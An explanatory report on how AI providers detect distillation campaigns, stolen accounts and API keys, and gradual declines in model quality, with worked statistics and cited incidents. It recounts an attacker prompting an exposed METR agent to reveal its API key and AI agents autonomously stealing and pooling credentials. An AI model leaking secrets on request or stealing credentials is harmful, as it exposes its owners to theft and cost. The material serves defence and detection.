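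Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. One developer in Anthropic's September disclosure sent more than 12,000 test requests, most of which failed, and then based a larger campaign on the ones that succeeded. The testing phase may be the best time to catch such an attacker, since it comes before most of the copying and produces an unusual number of failures.

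### Which campaigns a volume baseline could catch

Dividing requests by accounts and days gives a rough idea of how each campaign would have looked to a detector that counts an account's requests:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | Up to 860 |
| Zhipu, attempts to obtain reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
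| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July campaign | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |

(The Zhipu figure assumes that all of these requests went through the 273 accounts.)

The average user of the commercial platform that Nixon and colleagues studied sent about 53 requests a day, and most sent far fewer. Alibaba's peak rate was about 16 times that average. A provider could detect that rate with a volume baseline if it compared the accounts with other new accounts or with individual subscribers.

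A baseline for request volume might not catch such an account among professional programmers. A programmer who gives a coding agent 30 instructions in a day, each of which triggers 30 requests, sends 900 requests. Alibaba wanted answers to software engineering tasks, so its accounts may have resembled those of heavy coding users in both subject and volume.

The Moonshot relay would have escaped any reasonable limit on an account's volume. Its accounts averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days, so even one that sent them all on one day would have been close to the platform's average. Even if a tenth of the accounts had carried nine-tenths of the traffic, each of those would have sent only about 50 requests a day. Such a limit would also have missed the users in OpenAI's case, who sent four requests each.

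The middle of the table is harder to interpret, because accounts don't all last for a whole campaign. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. The figure of 26 requests a day per account for Alibaba is calculated as if all 25,000 accounts were active for 45 days. If only 3,500 had been active at any one time, as at the later peak, each would have sent about 180 requests a day. A provider can see each account's daily traffic, but outsiders can't tell from the published totals which accounts a volume test would have flagged.

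Request volume becomes useful again once the provider has linked the accounts by other means. Counted as one customer, the Moonshot relay sent about 30,000 requests a day and the users in OpenAI's case sent about 8,000, levels at which few new customers start.

### Indicators from the US agencies

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for three signs in particular.

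- **Heavy use relative to the subscription price.** A subscription charges a fixed monthly fee, so its value to a copyist grows with every request. According to the agencies, the accused companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and the same use would cost $6,000 at the provider's ordinary rates. The ratio of 30 would be remarkable if most subscribers had ratios below 5.
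- **Maximum use from the first day.** Someone who has bought an account for extraction has no reason to wait, and has a good reason to hurry if the provider may ban the account soon. An experienced customer who opens a second account may also start at full speed.
- **Throughput on the scale of a large business.** An individual's account that processes as much text as a company's has probably stopped serving one individual, unless it is running an agent.

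All three are signs of heavy use. They would help detect a campaign like Alibaba's at its peak, when each account was heavily used, but would do little to detect the Moonshot relay or the campaign that OpenAI found.

The agencies also found that the companies' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks the first one. The routes include direct access, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection and remove information about the user. If one kind of traffic vanishes from one route and appears on another within minutes, the switch links the traffic on the two routes. A provider needs data from both routes to notice the switch, so the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see.

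### How strong the evidence is

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It argued that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

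Moonshot issued its denial before Anthropic described the relay and before OpenAI's disclosure, so it wasn't responding to either. The denial also concerns a different claim. Even when a company has sent millions of requests to a rival's model, it can be unclear how much they contributed to a particular product. Some of the traffic may have had another purpose. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal research software, and it is unclear whether the total of 151 million exchanges excludes this work.

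The evidence about who sent the requests varies in quality. Anthropic's grounds in February were fairly specific, because metadata is unlikely to match the profiles of senior employees by chance. Anthropic has not published the metadata, though, so outsiders cannot check the match. In September it again expressed high confidence, but it gave no comparable grounds for attributing the requests to Alibaba.

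OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but did not say how many of the 15,000 users this covered. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. When CyberScoop asked for more, OpenAI declined for security reasons.

Proxy networks make attribution harder because competitors share them. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking such accounts identifies who runs them, but not which customer sent which request.

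The accusers broadly agree. Five of the seven developers in Anthropic's September disclosure also appear in the agencies' advisory, and Just Security treats OpenAI's memo to Congress as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because the American companies share indicators with each other and the agencies may have relied partly on information from them.

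The advisory also contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of models. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial and political interest in reporting distillation. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that both companies pressed the US government to act and presented distillation as a national security threat, and that officials then threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. In its February disclosure, Anthropic cited the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. These interests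 don't make the traffic figures false, but they give the companies a reason to publish their most striking cases and to count generously.

The biggest gap in the companies' disclosures is that they don't show how accurate the detectors are. Companies can report only the campaigns they caught, so they can't show what share of all campaigns that was. The ones they missed may well have been more varied in wording or more thinly spread. The companies also don't publish false positive rates. If OpenAI acts against 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% belong to innocent customers, it wrongly affects 200 customers that week. The true percentage could be much lower or higher.

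## How does a hijacked account or stolen key give itself away?

An intruder who steals a password has to sign in, so the provider can check where the sign-in comes from and which device sends it before the intruder does anything else. With a stolen API key there is no sign-in, because the intruder's software attaches the key to each request, so the provider can judge only how the key is used.

Some thieves also get into personal accounts without signing in. A website gives each signed-in user a session token, a piece of data that saves them from re-entering the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session the owner has already opened. Anthropic found criminals who disguised malware as popular coding tools to collect session tokens as well as keys.

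### Scoring a sign-in

Many websites ask for extra proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, when a sign-in looks suspicious. Few of them explain how they decide. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, with data from LinkedIn. Their method compares how common a feature is among all users with how common it is for this user:

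ratio = (share of all sign-ins with the feature) / (share of this user's sign-ins with the feature)

Suppose 20% of all sign-ins come from one country, but only 0.1% of this user's do. The ratio is 20 / 0.1 = 200. If attackers use that country as often as users in general do, an attacker's sign-in is 200 times as likely as the user's to come from it. The user's home country might account for 30% of all sign-ins and 99% of this user's. Its ratio is about 0.3, so signing in from there is evidence that the sign-in is genuine.

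The full score multiplies the ratios for several features. It also includes each feature's reputation, such as the estimated probability that a sign-in from a given network address is an attack. A final term adjusts for how often attackers target the account and how often its owner signs in.

If one in 10,000 sign-ins with a correct password is an attack, a likelihood ratio of 200 raises the odds of an attack to only about 1 to 50. That is a good reason to ask for a code, but not to lock the account.

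The 0.1% figure will usually be an estimate, since a user would need at least 1,000 sign-ins for exactly one in a thousand to come from a particular country. A user who has never signed in from that country has a share of zero, which would make the formula divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen addresses. If a user has signed in nine times from nine addresses and the method allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12.

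The method gives a higher probability to an unknown address from a familiar internet provider than to one from an unfamiliar country. In the first version, a sign-in from a new country was still half as probable as one from the most common provider, and the researchers judged this penalty far too small. After they changed how much probability they reserved for values not seen before, one version of the detector caught 88% of attacks instead of 43%, at the same false-alarm rate.

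### How well sign-in scores work

Freeman and colleagues used six months of sign-ins as the reference set and tested the method on the next six months. The test data contained about 300,000 legitimate sign-ins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The detector considered only the network address and the text with which a browser identifies itself. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught these shares of the attacks:

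| What the score includes | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Network address only | 44% |
| Browser only | 47% |
| Both, simply multiplied | 75% |
| Both, with weights learned from confirmed attacks | 89% |

A new service with no record of confirmed attacks could therefore still start with the simple product.

For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that flags any sign-in from a country new to the user. It flagged 3.7% of legitimate sign-ins and caught 99% of the botnet's, but only 6.7% of the compromised accounts. The weighted score caught 95% of the botnet's sign-ins and 77% of the compromised accounts. The country rule caught few compromised accounts partly because the thefts in the data had got past LinkedIn's existing defences. Those defences already checked countries, so the remaining thefts were mostly ones that the rule could not catch.

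Freeman and colleagues also simulated four kinds of attacker, all of whom knew the victims' passwords. They then repeated the tests without the reputation data:

| Attack | Detected with reputation data | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script on a hosting service | over 99% | 99% |
| Simulated botnet with random browsers | 99% | 97% |
| Attacker who signs in from the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
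| Attacker who also copies the victim's browser | 74% | 19% |
| Real botnet | 95% | 99% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% | 60% |

An attacker who copies both the user's country and browser is a realistic threat, because a fake sign-in page can record both along with the password. The user's own profile gives little protection against this attacker, and detection depends mostly on knowing which addresses attackers use. Reputation can also mislead. The real botnet was easier to catch without it, because LinkedIn had not rated its addresses or browsers as especially abusive.

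With a false positive rate of 10%, someone who signs in every working day faces an extra check about twice a month. Freeman and colleagues use this rate as a reasonable example and leave the choice of rate to each business. Most users might put up with entering a code that often, but few would accept having their account suspended that often.

### Many accounts that change in the same way

If an intruder gets past the sign-in check, the provider can still compare what the account does next with what it did before. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013), in *COMPA*, built a detector for social networks that does this in four steps:

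1. COMPA builds a profile of each account from its past messages. According to The Daily Dot, this covers when the user posts, what language and software they use, what kinds of link they send and whom they contact.
2. It scores each new message by how far it departs from the sender's profile.
3. It groups similar messages from different accounts.
4. It treats the accounts in a group as compromised if enough of the messages break their senders' profiles.

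The last two steps prevent many false alarms. Suppose 5% of honest messages break the sender's profile, because people travel, buy new phones and take up new interests. A detector that judged each message alone would flag all of these. If it raised an alarm only when at least five of ten similar messages broke their senders' profiles, it would flag about one in 16,000 groups of honest messages. This assumes that honest users change independently, which isn't true if many of them adopt the same new app at once.

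Egele and colleagues report high precision on 1.4 billion Twitter and 106 million Facebook messages. But a thief who sends an unusual message from a single hijacked account could still escape detection, because there is no group to compare it with.

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) examines the hijacking of well-known media and business accounts, where a single false message can do great damage. There is some evidence that comparing messages with an account's own past behaviour helps detect such hijackings. One of the researchers told Threatpost, in *Two-Factor Authentication No Cure-All for Twitter Security Woes*, that their system, COMPA, rated a tweet from the hijacked Associated Press account as very anomalous. When the restaurant chain Chipotle faked a hack of its own account in 2013, COMPA found that the messages matched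 the account's past behaviour, The Daily Dot reports. These two cases, in which the correct answer is publicly known, illustrate the method but don't show how often it is right.

### What thieves do with model access

Attackers have sold stolen access to AI models since at least 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an early case in which attackers stole cloud credentials from a system with a known software flaw and tried to use them on ten model services. Sysdig concluded that they intended to sell the access while the account's owner paid the bill. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold rise in requests made with stolen access in July 2024. Most were for role-playing conversations, according to CyberInsider, and the most common languages were English and Korean.

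In February 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft said the group collected customers' logins from public sources, used them to reach services such as Azure OpenAI, altered what the models would do, and sold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities (Claims Journal, 2025). In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft announced that it was naming the main developers of the group's tools in court.

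By 2026 many thieves were using the keys for their own attacks. Anthropic reports one case in which criminals broke into several companies, stole AI keys from them, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One member of the same loose group had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside. Anthropic says these thieves took the AI keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own.

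Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent belonging to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and prompted the agent to reveal its key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000 by METR's estimate, or nearly $29,000 a day.

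Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets language models operate hacking tools. They took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that each one worked and added it to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys for the model requests they needed to find more keys. Amazon learned this from records that the agents sent to its decoy servers, and it warns that some of the listed targets may not have been breached.

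Microsoft published a faster case on 5 November. An AI agent searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and found a secret that a cloud application used to identify itself. The agent was stealing data from the owner's storage five minutes after the search began. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was one observed case, not an average. The secret was not a key to a model, but an agent could find an exposed model key in the same way.

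### Signs that a key has a new user

A server using an API key has no browser or face to check, and it can't enter a code from a phone. In other ways, keys are easier to profile than people, because a finished program tends to do the same work in the same way every day. Changes in that routine therefore deserve attention.

- **New models.** A company that has always used one cheap model for sorting emails suddenly requests the most expensive one. A thief who resells access has customers who want the best models, and a thief who runs hacking agents needs a capable model too.
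- **New regions.** Requests arrive from countries or networks that the key has never used. A company's servers usually stay where they are, so this evidence is stronger for a key than for a person who travels.
- **Use round the clock.** Resold access may serve people in many time zones, and agents don't sleep. If a key normally has no traffic between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m., a few dozen requests at night stand out even though they hardly change the daily total.
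- **Jumps in spending.** Resellers described by Anthropic use each stolen key until its allowance runs out, which produces an abrupt rise that the median-based score for an account's own history should catch.
- **Probes.** Before they use or sell a key, thieves find out whether it works and what it can reach. The provider may see a burst of tiny requests to many models, including some that the account has no permission to use.

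Probes are an especially useful sign because they can come before most of the damage. A thief doesn't know how the owner has set up the account, so some of the first attempts are likely to fail. In the Microsoft case, a group of requests failed because the agent used the wrong version of the interface. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. The owner's program would already have used the right version. But developers make similar mistakes when they try out new features, so a failed request is stronger evidence of theft on a key that runs a finished product than on one used for testing.

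A provider could score these changes with the ratio that Freeman and colleagues use for sign-ins. If 10% of all requests on the service go to a certain model but only 0.05% of a key's requests do, a request from that key to that model has a ratio of 200. But multiplying the ratios for several features is riskier than it is for sign-ins, because a product launch can change a key's model, region and hours all at once.

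The subject of the requests can help to distinguish a company's newly launched agent from a thief using its key. The new agent will probably work on the company's own code, documents or customers. The thieves in Anthropic's case used their victim's key to attack a French retail chain and probe an identity service, neither of which was connected to the key's owner. This test is less useful if the owner is a security firm that tests other companies' systems.

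### Travellers, new devices and shared keys

A sign-in score can stay low when only one thing changes for an innocent reason. Suppose the user from the earlier example visits the country with a ratio of 200 and takes their usual laptop. If 2% of all users have its browser version but 90% of this user's sign-ins come from it, the browser's ratio is about 0.022 and the combined score is about 4.4. Suppose instead that the user stays at home and buys a new phone, whose browser accounts for 2% of all sign-ins and an estimated 0.1% of this user's. The browser's ratio is 20, but the home country's low ratio reduces the combined score to about 6.

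A user who buys a new phone while abroad scores 200 × 20 = 4,000. A thief with a different phone in the same country would score the same, unless the thief's IP address had a bad reputation. The provider therefore has to ask for further proof, which shouldn't depend on the phone the user may have just lost.

Theft of a shared key is harder to detect because the baseline describes a whole team. If 20 developers use one key for different projects, in different languages and at different hours, almost any request from a thief will resemble something that one of them has done. A leak also forces the company to replace the key everywhere at once. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) describes an attack on an employee who had stored several AI keys on a desktop computer, including some that the team shared. The company replaced every AI key that its developers and agents used, which took much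 working time and disrupted its products.

If each program has its own key, the company can cancel one key without stopping the other programs. The provider can help by recording which program each key is for.

Checking network addresses won't expose a thief who works from inside the victim's systems. Biometric Update reports that Google's investigators found an attacker running a group of agents inside an organisation's cloud account, so the agents' requests came from the organisation's legitimate addresses. A provider that trusted all traffic from the customer's usual network would have missed the attack. It would have had to detect the agents by the timing, volume or subject matter of their requests.

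### A thief who uses little

Some thieves avoid the abrupt rise in spending. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that the security company Bitsight found for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. A buyer who sets the budget low enough can keep each owner's bill close to normal. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claims about the tool's results, but the budget setting would not be hard to build.

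Small thefts take much longer to detect. Consider again an account that sends an average of 300 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50. A thief who adds 100 requests a day raises the total by two standard deviations, which is below a threshold of 4. If the provider adds up the daily differences over *n* days, the score grows with the square root of *n*:

score = (extra requests per day / standard deviation) × √*n*

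| Extra requests per day | Score after one day | Days to reach a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 400 |

These times assume that the owner's habits stay the same and that each day varies independently. An owner whose use grows by 10 requests a day over a year would produce the same score as the most cautious thief in the table, so a volume baseline can't realistically catch that thief.

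A thief who sends only 10 requests a day through each stolen key needs 2,000 keys to send 20,000 requests a day, and may leave a pattern across the accounts. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist's software found exposed keys, checked them and rotated requests among them to blend in with the owners' traffic.

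The provider can look for this pattern as COMPA does, by checking whether many unrelated customers have started to do the same unusual thing. A few requests about scanning websites may mean little on one retailer's key. If the same instructions appear in one week on the keys of a retailer, a school and a law firm, and none of them had sent anything similar before, theft is a much more likely explanation. Before concluding that the keys were stolen, the provider would have to check whether all three had adopted the same new software tool, as with any group of linked accounts.

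An attacker who has a single key and makes modest use of it creates no such group. If they also ask about the same subjects as the owner, from the owner's network and during the owner's working hours, the provider has no behavioural evidence. The owner might still notice requests in the logs that none of their programs sent.

### Short-lived keys and spending caps

Detection takes time, because the provider has to collect evidence and someone has to act on it. A customer can limit the damage in advance with controls that don't depend on recognising the thief:

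| Control | What it limits | When it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | How long a copied key works | The thief can obtain each new key |
| Spending cap | How much the thief can cost the owner | The thief needs few requests |
| Address restriction | Where the key works | The thief is inside the owner's network |
| Behavioural detection | Use that differs from the owner's | The thief behaves like the owner |

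The METR theft cost $600,000 in three weeks, or about $1,200 an hour at an even rate. At that rate, a key that expired after a day would have limited the loss to about $29,000, and one that expired after an hour to about $1,200, if the attacker couldn't get a new one. But the attacker got the key by asking an exposed agent for it, and could presumably have asked for each new key as long as the control page stayed open.

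Anthropic describes two ways attackers kept their access after victims replaced stolen credentials. Malware disguised as coding tools stayed on victims' computers and sent the attackers new sessions after the owners had reset the old ones. Other criminals used stolen access to create new keys inside the victim's account, and these kept working after the owner cancelled the original. The provider should therefore check each new key, especially if it was created after a suspicious sign-in or an unusual request.

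Even a one-hour key lifetime is long compared with the five minutes in the Microsoft case. An hour's limit still prevents most of the loss when someone steals model access, because they need time to use it, but someone who steals stored data may need the key only once.

Microsoft recommends that customers avoid storing secrets in code where a service supports managed identities, according to Infobae. With these, the cloud platform confirms which application is making a request, so developers have no secret to copy into a file. The owner of an exposed secret has to cancel it, because deleting it from a file leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps. In a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, an ARTEX agent found eight of nine secrets that researchers had planted in a simulated code store, Help Net Security reports. One of the eight was a key that the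 developer had removed in the next version.

Spending caps limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft, but the cap has to leave room for the owner's busiest days. Suppose a company usually spends $200 a day and has never spent more than $1,000, so it sets a daily cap of $1,500. On a usual day, a thief can spend nearly $1,300 without reaching the cap, or about $27,000 in three weeks. A baseline would catch this much sooner, because the daily total would be well above the company's previous high. If the thief does reach the cap, the company's own service may stop working, and a monthly cap could keep it offline for weeks.

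Spending caps complement baselines by limiting the charges a thief can run up before detection. With a daily cap of $1,500 and detection within two days, the bill for the theft can't exceed $3,000.

Short-lived keys can make detection harder. A key that lasts an hour never builds up a history, so a provider that keeps a separate baseline for each key would have nothing to compare new activity with. The provider has to keep one baseline for each program or customer that receives the keys, so that it carries over when a key expires.

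## How is a gradual decline in a model's performance detected?

A baseline of customer behaviour can miss a decline in the model itself, so the provider also has to compare the model's latest answers with its earlier ones.

### What to measure

The simplest baseline is the model's score on a fixed test set, since harder questions would lower the score of an unchanged model. The questions also have to stay private. If they appear on the web, a later version may be trained on the answers, and its score could rise while its ability falls.

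A total score can hide a large decline in one subject. Suppose a test has 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics, and the model normally gets 92% right on every topic. If its chemistry score falls to 72%, the total falls only to 90%. With 500 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) is about 1.2 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. With 50 questions, the standard error is 3.8 points, and a fall of 20 is more than five times that. The provider should score each topic separately, and each group of users too, for instance by asking the same questions in several languages.

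Live traffic offers further measures that don't require a list of correct answers:

- **Refusal rate.** The share of requests that the model declines may rise after a change to its training or instructions.
- **Error rate.** The provider can count failed tool calls, code that doesn't run and answers in the wrong language.
- **User feedback.** Ratings and complaints cover tasks that the test set lacks, but few users send them, and a rumour that the model has got worse may prompt more.

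These measures also change when users' requests change. To distinguish this from a change in the model, the provider can keep a frozen earlier version and give both versions the same requests. If refusals rise from 2% to 3% and the frozen version also refuses 3% of the new requests, the rise is probably due to the requests.

A frozen version also makes small differences on the test set easier to see, because both versions can answer the same questions. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the old version alone answers 25 correctly and the new version alone answers 10, so the score falls by 3 points. If the versions were equally good, the gap between these counts would have a standard error of √35, or about 5.9. The actual gap of 15 is about 2.5 standard errors. If each version had answered a different set of 500 questions, the same 3-point fall would have been only 1.6 standard errors.

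The provider should also keep the frozen version's original answers. If a server fault harms every model on that server, both versions will get worse together and comparing them won't reveal the decline.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A rule that compares each week with the one before can miss a slow decline, just as it can miss a slow rise in an account's requests. Comparing each week with the original baseline works better, but the threshold has to be high enough that chance variation doesn't set off an alarm, so detecting a decline can take a long time.

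A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the shortfalls from successive tests:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (baseline − score) − *k*)

Here *S*ₜ is the running total after week *t*, starting from zero. Subtracting the allowance *k* every week keeps small chance shortfalls from building up. The total can't go below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later decline.

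Take a baseline of 92% on 500 questions, a fall of 0.5 points a week, *k* = 0.6 (half a standard error) and an alarm when the total exceeds 4.8 (four standard errors). For comparison, a simple threshold raises an alarm when one score is more than three standard errors, or about 3.6 points, below the baseline. Without any chance variation, the results are:

| Week | Score | Shortfall | Running total | Alarm |
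|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.5 | 0 | |
| 2 | 91.0% | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| 3 | 90.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 | |
| 4 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 2.7 | |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.5 | 4.6 | |
| 6 | 89.0% | 3.0 | 7.0 | CUSUM |
| 7 | 88.5% | 3.5 | 9.9 | CUSUM |
| 8 | 88.0% | 4.0 | 13.3 | CUSUM and threshold |

The chart also suggests that the decline began around week 1, when the total was last zero. The provider can then look for changes it made at about that time.

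Real scores vary by chance, so a single low score can cross the threshold early, which narrows the chart's two-week lead. The chart has a much bigger advantage when the decline is small and then stops. If the score drops by 1.2 points and stays there, the chart takes about 8 weeks on average to raise an alarm, while the threshold takes about 45.

However, with weekly tests of an unchanged model, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 6 years, compared with every 14 years for the threshold. Raising the chart's alarm level from 4.8 to about 5.8 would make the two rates equal, and the chart in the example would still raise its alarm in week 6.

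These averages apply if the provider knows the baseline exactly and chance variation has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The variation is usually smaller on a fixed test set, because the same questions are easy or hard every week. The provider can measure it by testing an unchanged model many times.

If each of ten releases lowers the model's score by half a point and the provider resets the baseline every time, the chart may not show the total loss of 5 points. As with customers' traffic, the provider should also compare the latest version with a much older one.

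### Comparing whole answers

A test score measures only whether each answer is right, and many tasks, such as conversation, have no single right answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare distributions of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference version and the current service, collects several answers to each, and checks whether the two samples could have come from the same model.

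The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, as Liu and colleagues' detector does for queries. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. If each word is one token, "The museum opened in 1902" and "The museum closed in 1902" match at four positions out of five. A model has probably changed if its answers match the reference answers less often than the reference answers match one another. Both methods base the threshold on chance differences between reference samples.

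Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that had been quantised or watermarked. Quantising stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to its text. Each test had the model continue 25 Wikipedia passages, an average of ten times each. At a false positive rate of 5%, the median true positive rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantisation, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32.

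The test also detected further training more than half the time, even after only one pass through 1,000 examples. This held when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A provider may therefore notice a change without testing the subject it was meant to affect.

Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from the model Meta published. Some differed as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

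A model's output distribution can change without its quality falling. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' output distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy. A provider can use the test to decide when to investigate, but still needs scored questions to find out whether quality fell.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later methods need far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely first tokens of its answer. Almost any change to the model shifts these probabilities slightly. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Only 23%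 of the services the researchers reached on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities, but a provider can always read those of its own models.

The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes by comparing each day's measurements with the previous day's. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. Day-to-day comparison suits sudden changes, but detecting a slow decline requires comparing measurements with a fixed reference.

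The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed reference and needs only the text of the answers. At its least random setting, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and the first token varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

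Such sensitive tests also flag harmless updates, so a provider that updates its model often would find them most useful between updates, when the model should not change.

Making a test tolerate harmless changes can make it too weak to detect harmful ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a customer who suspects that a service secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Honest services differ in how random their answers are and what hidden instructions they add, so the researchers set thresholds that allowed for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With these thresholds, Gao and colleagues' test failed to detect a service that substituted another model for 10% of 200 requests in the main experiments with short answers. The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also failed to detect it.

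*API-TAIL* proposes adjusting for any shift that affects all answers and then counting the individual answers that still look improbable. This method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. A provider that tests its own model has an easier task, because it knows its settings and can collect a separate reference for each.

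A pass applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' method to resold model access, warns that a pass does not prove that a reseller supplies the right model.

### Faults in the service around the model

A decline in the answers often has nothing to do with the model's training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which users noticed the problem before the company's tests did. Complaints about Claude began in early August 2025, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. They became more frequent and persistent, and in late August the company opened an investigation that uncovered three faults:

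- **Misdirected requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work over its servers made the error more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code.
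- **Lost words.** A code change in late August exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares models for Google's TPU chips. It sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

The first fault was hard to find partly because it was small. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, a test score of 92% would have fallen by only about 0.7 points, less than the standard error of a 500-question test. Some users noticed a much larger decline because, after one request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misdirected message.

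Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still reaches the right result. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Specific examples from users helped the engineers separate the faults. To trace the lost words, they wrote a small program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault for months. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters. Tests can detect misdirected requests only if they run on the systems that serve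 customers, and Anthropic said it would run quality tests on those systems continuously.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, and traces a month of complaints to three product changes. The model and the API had not changed. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and instructed the model to keep its answers short. Its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

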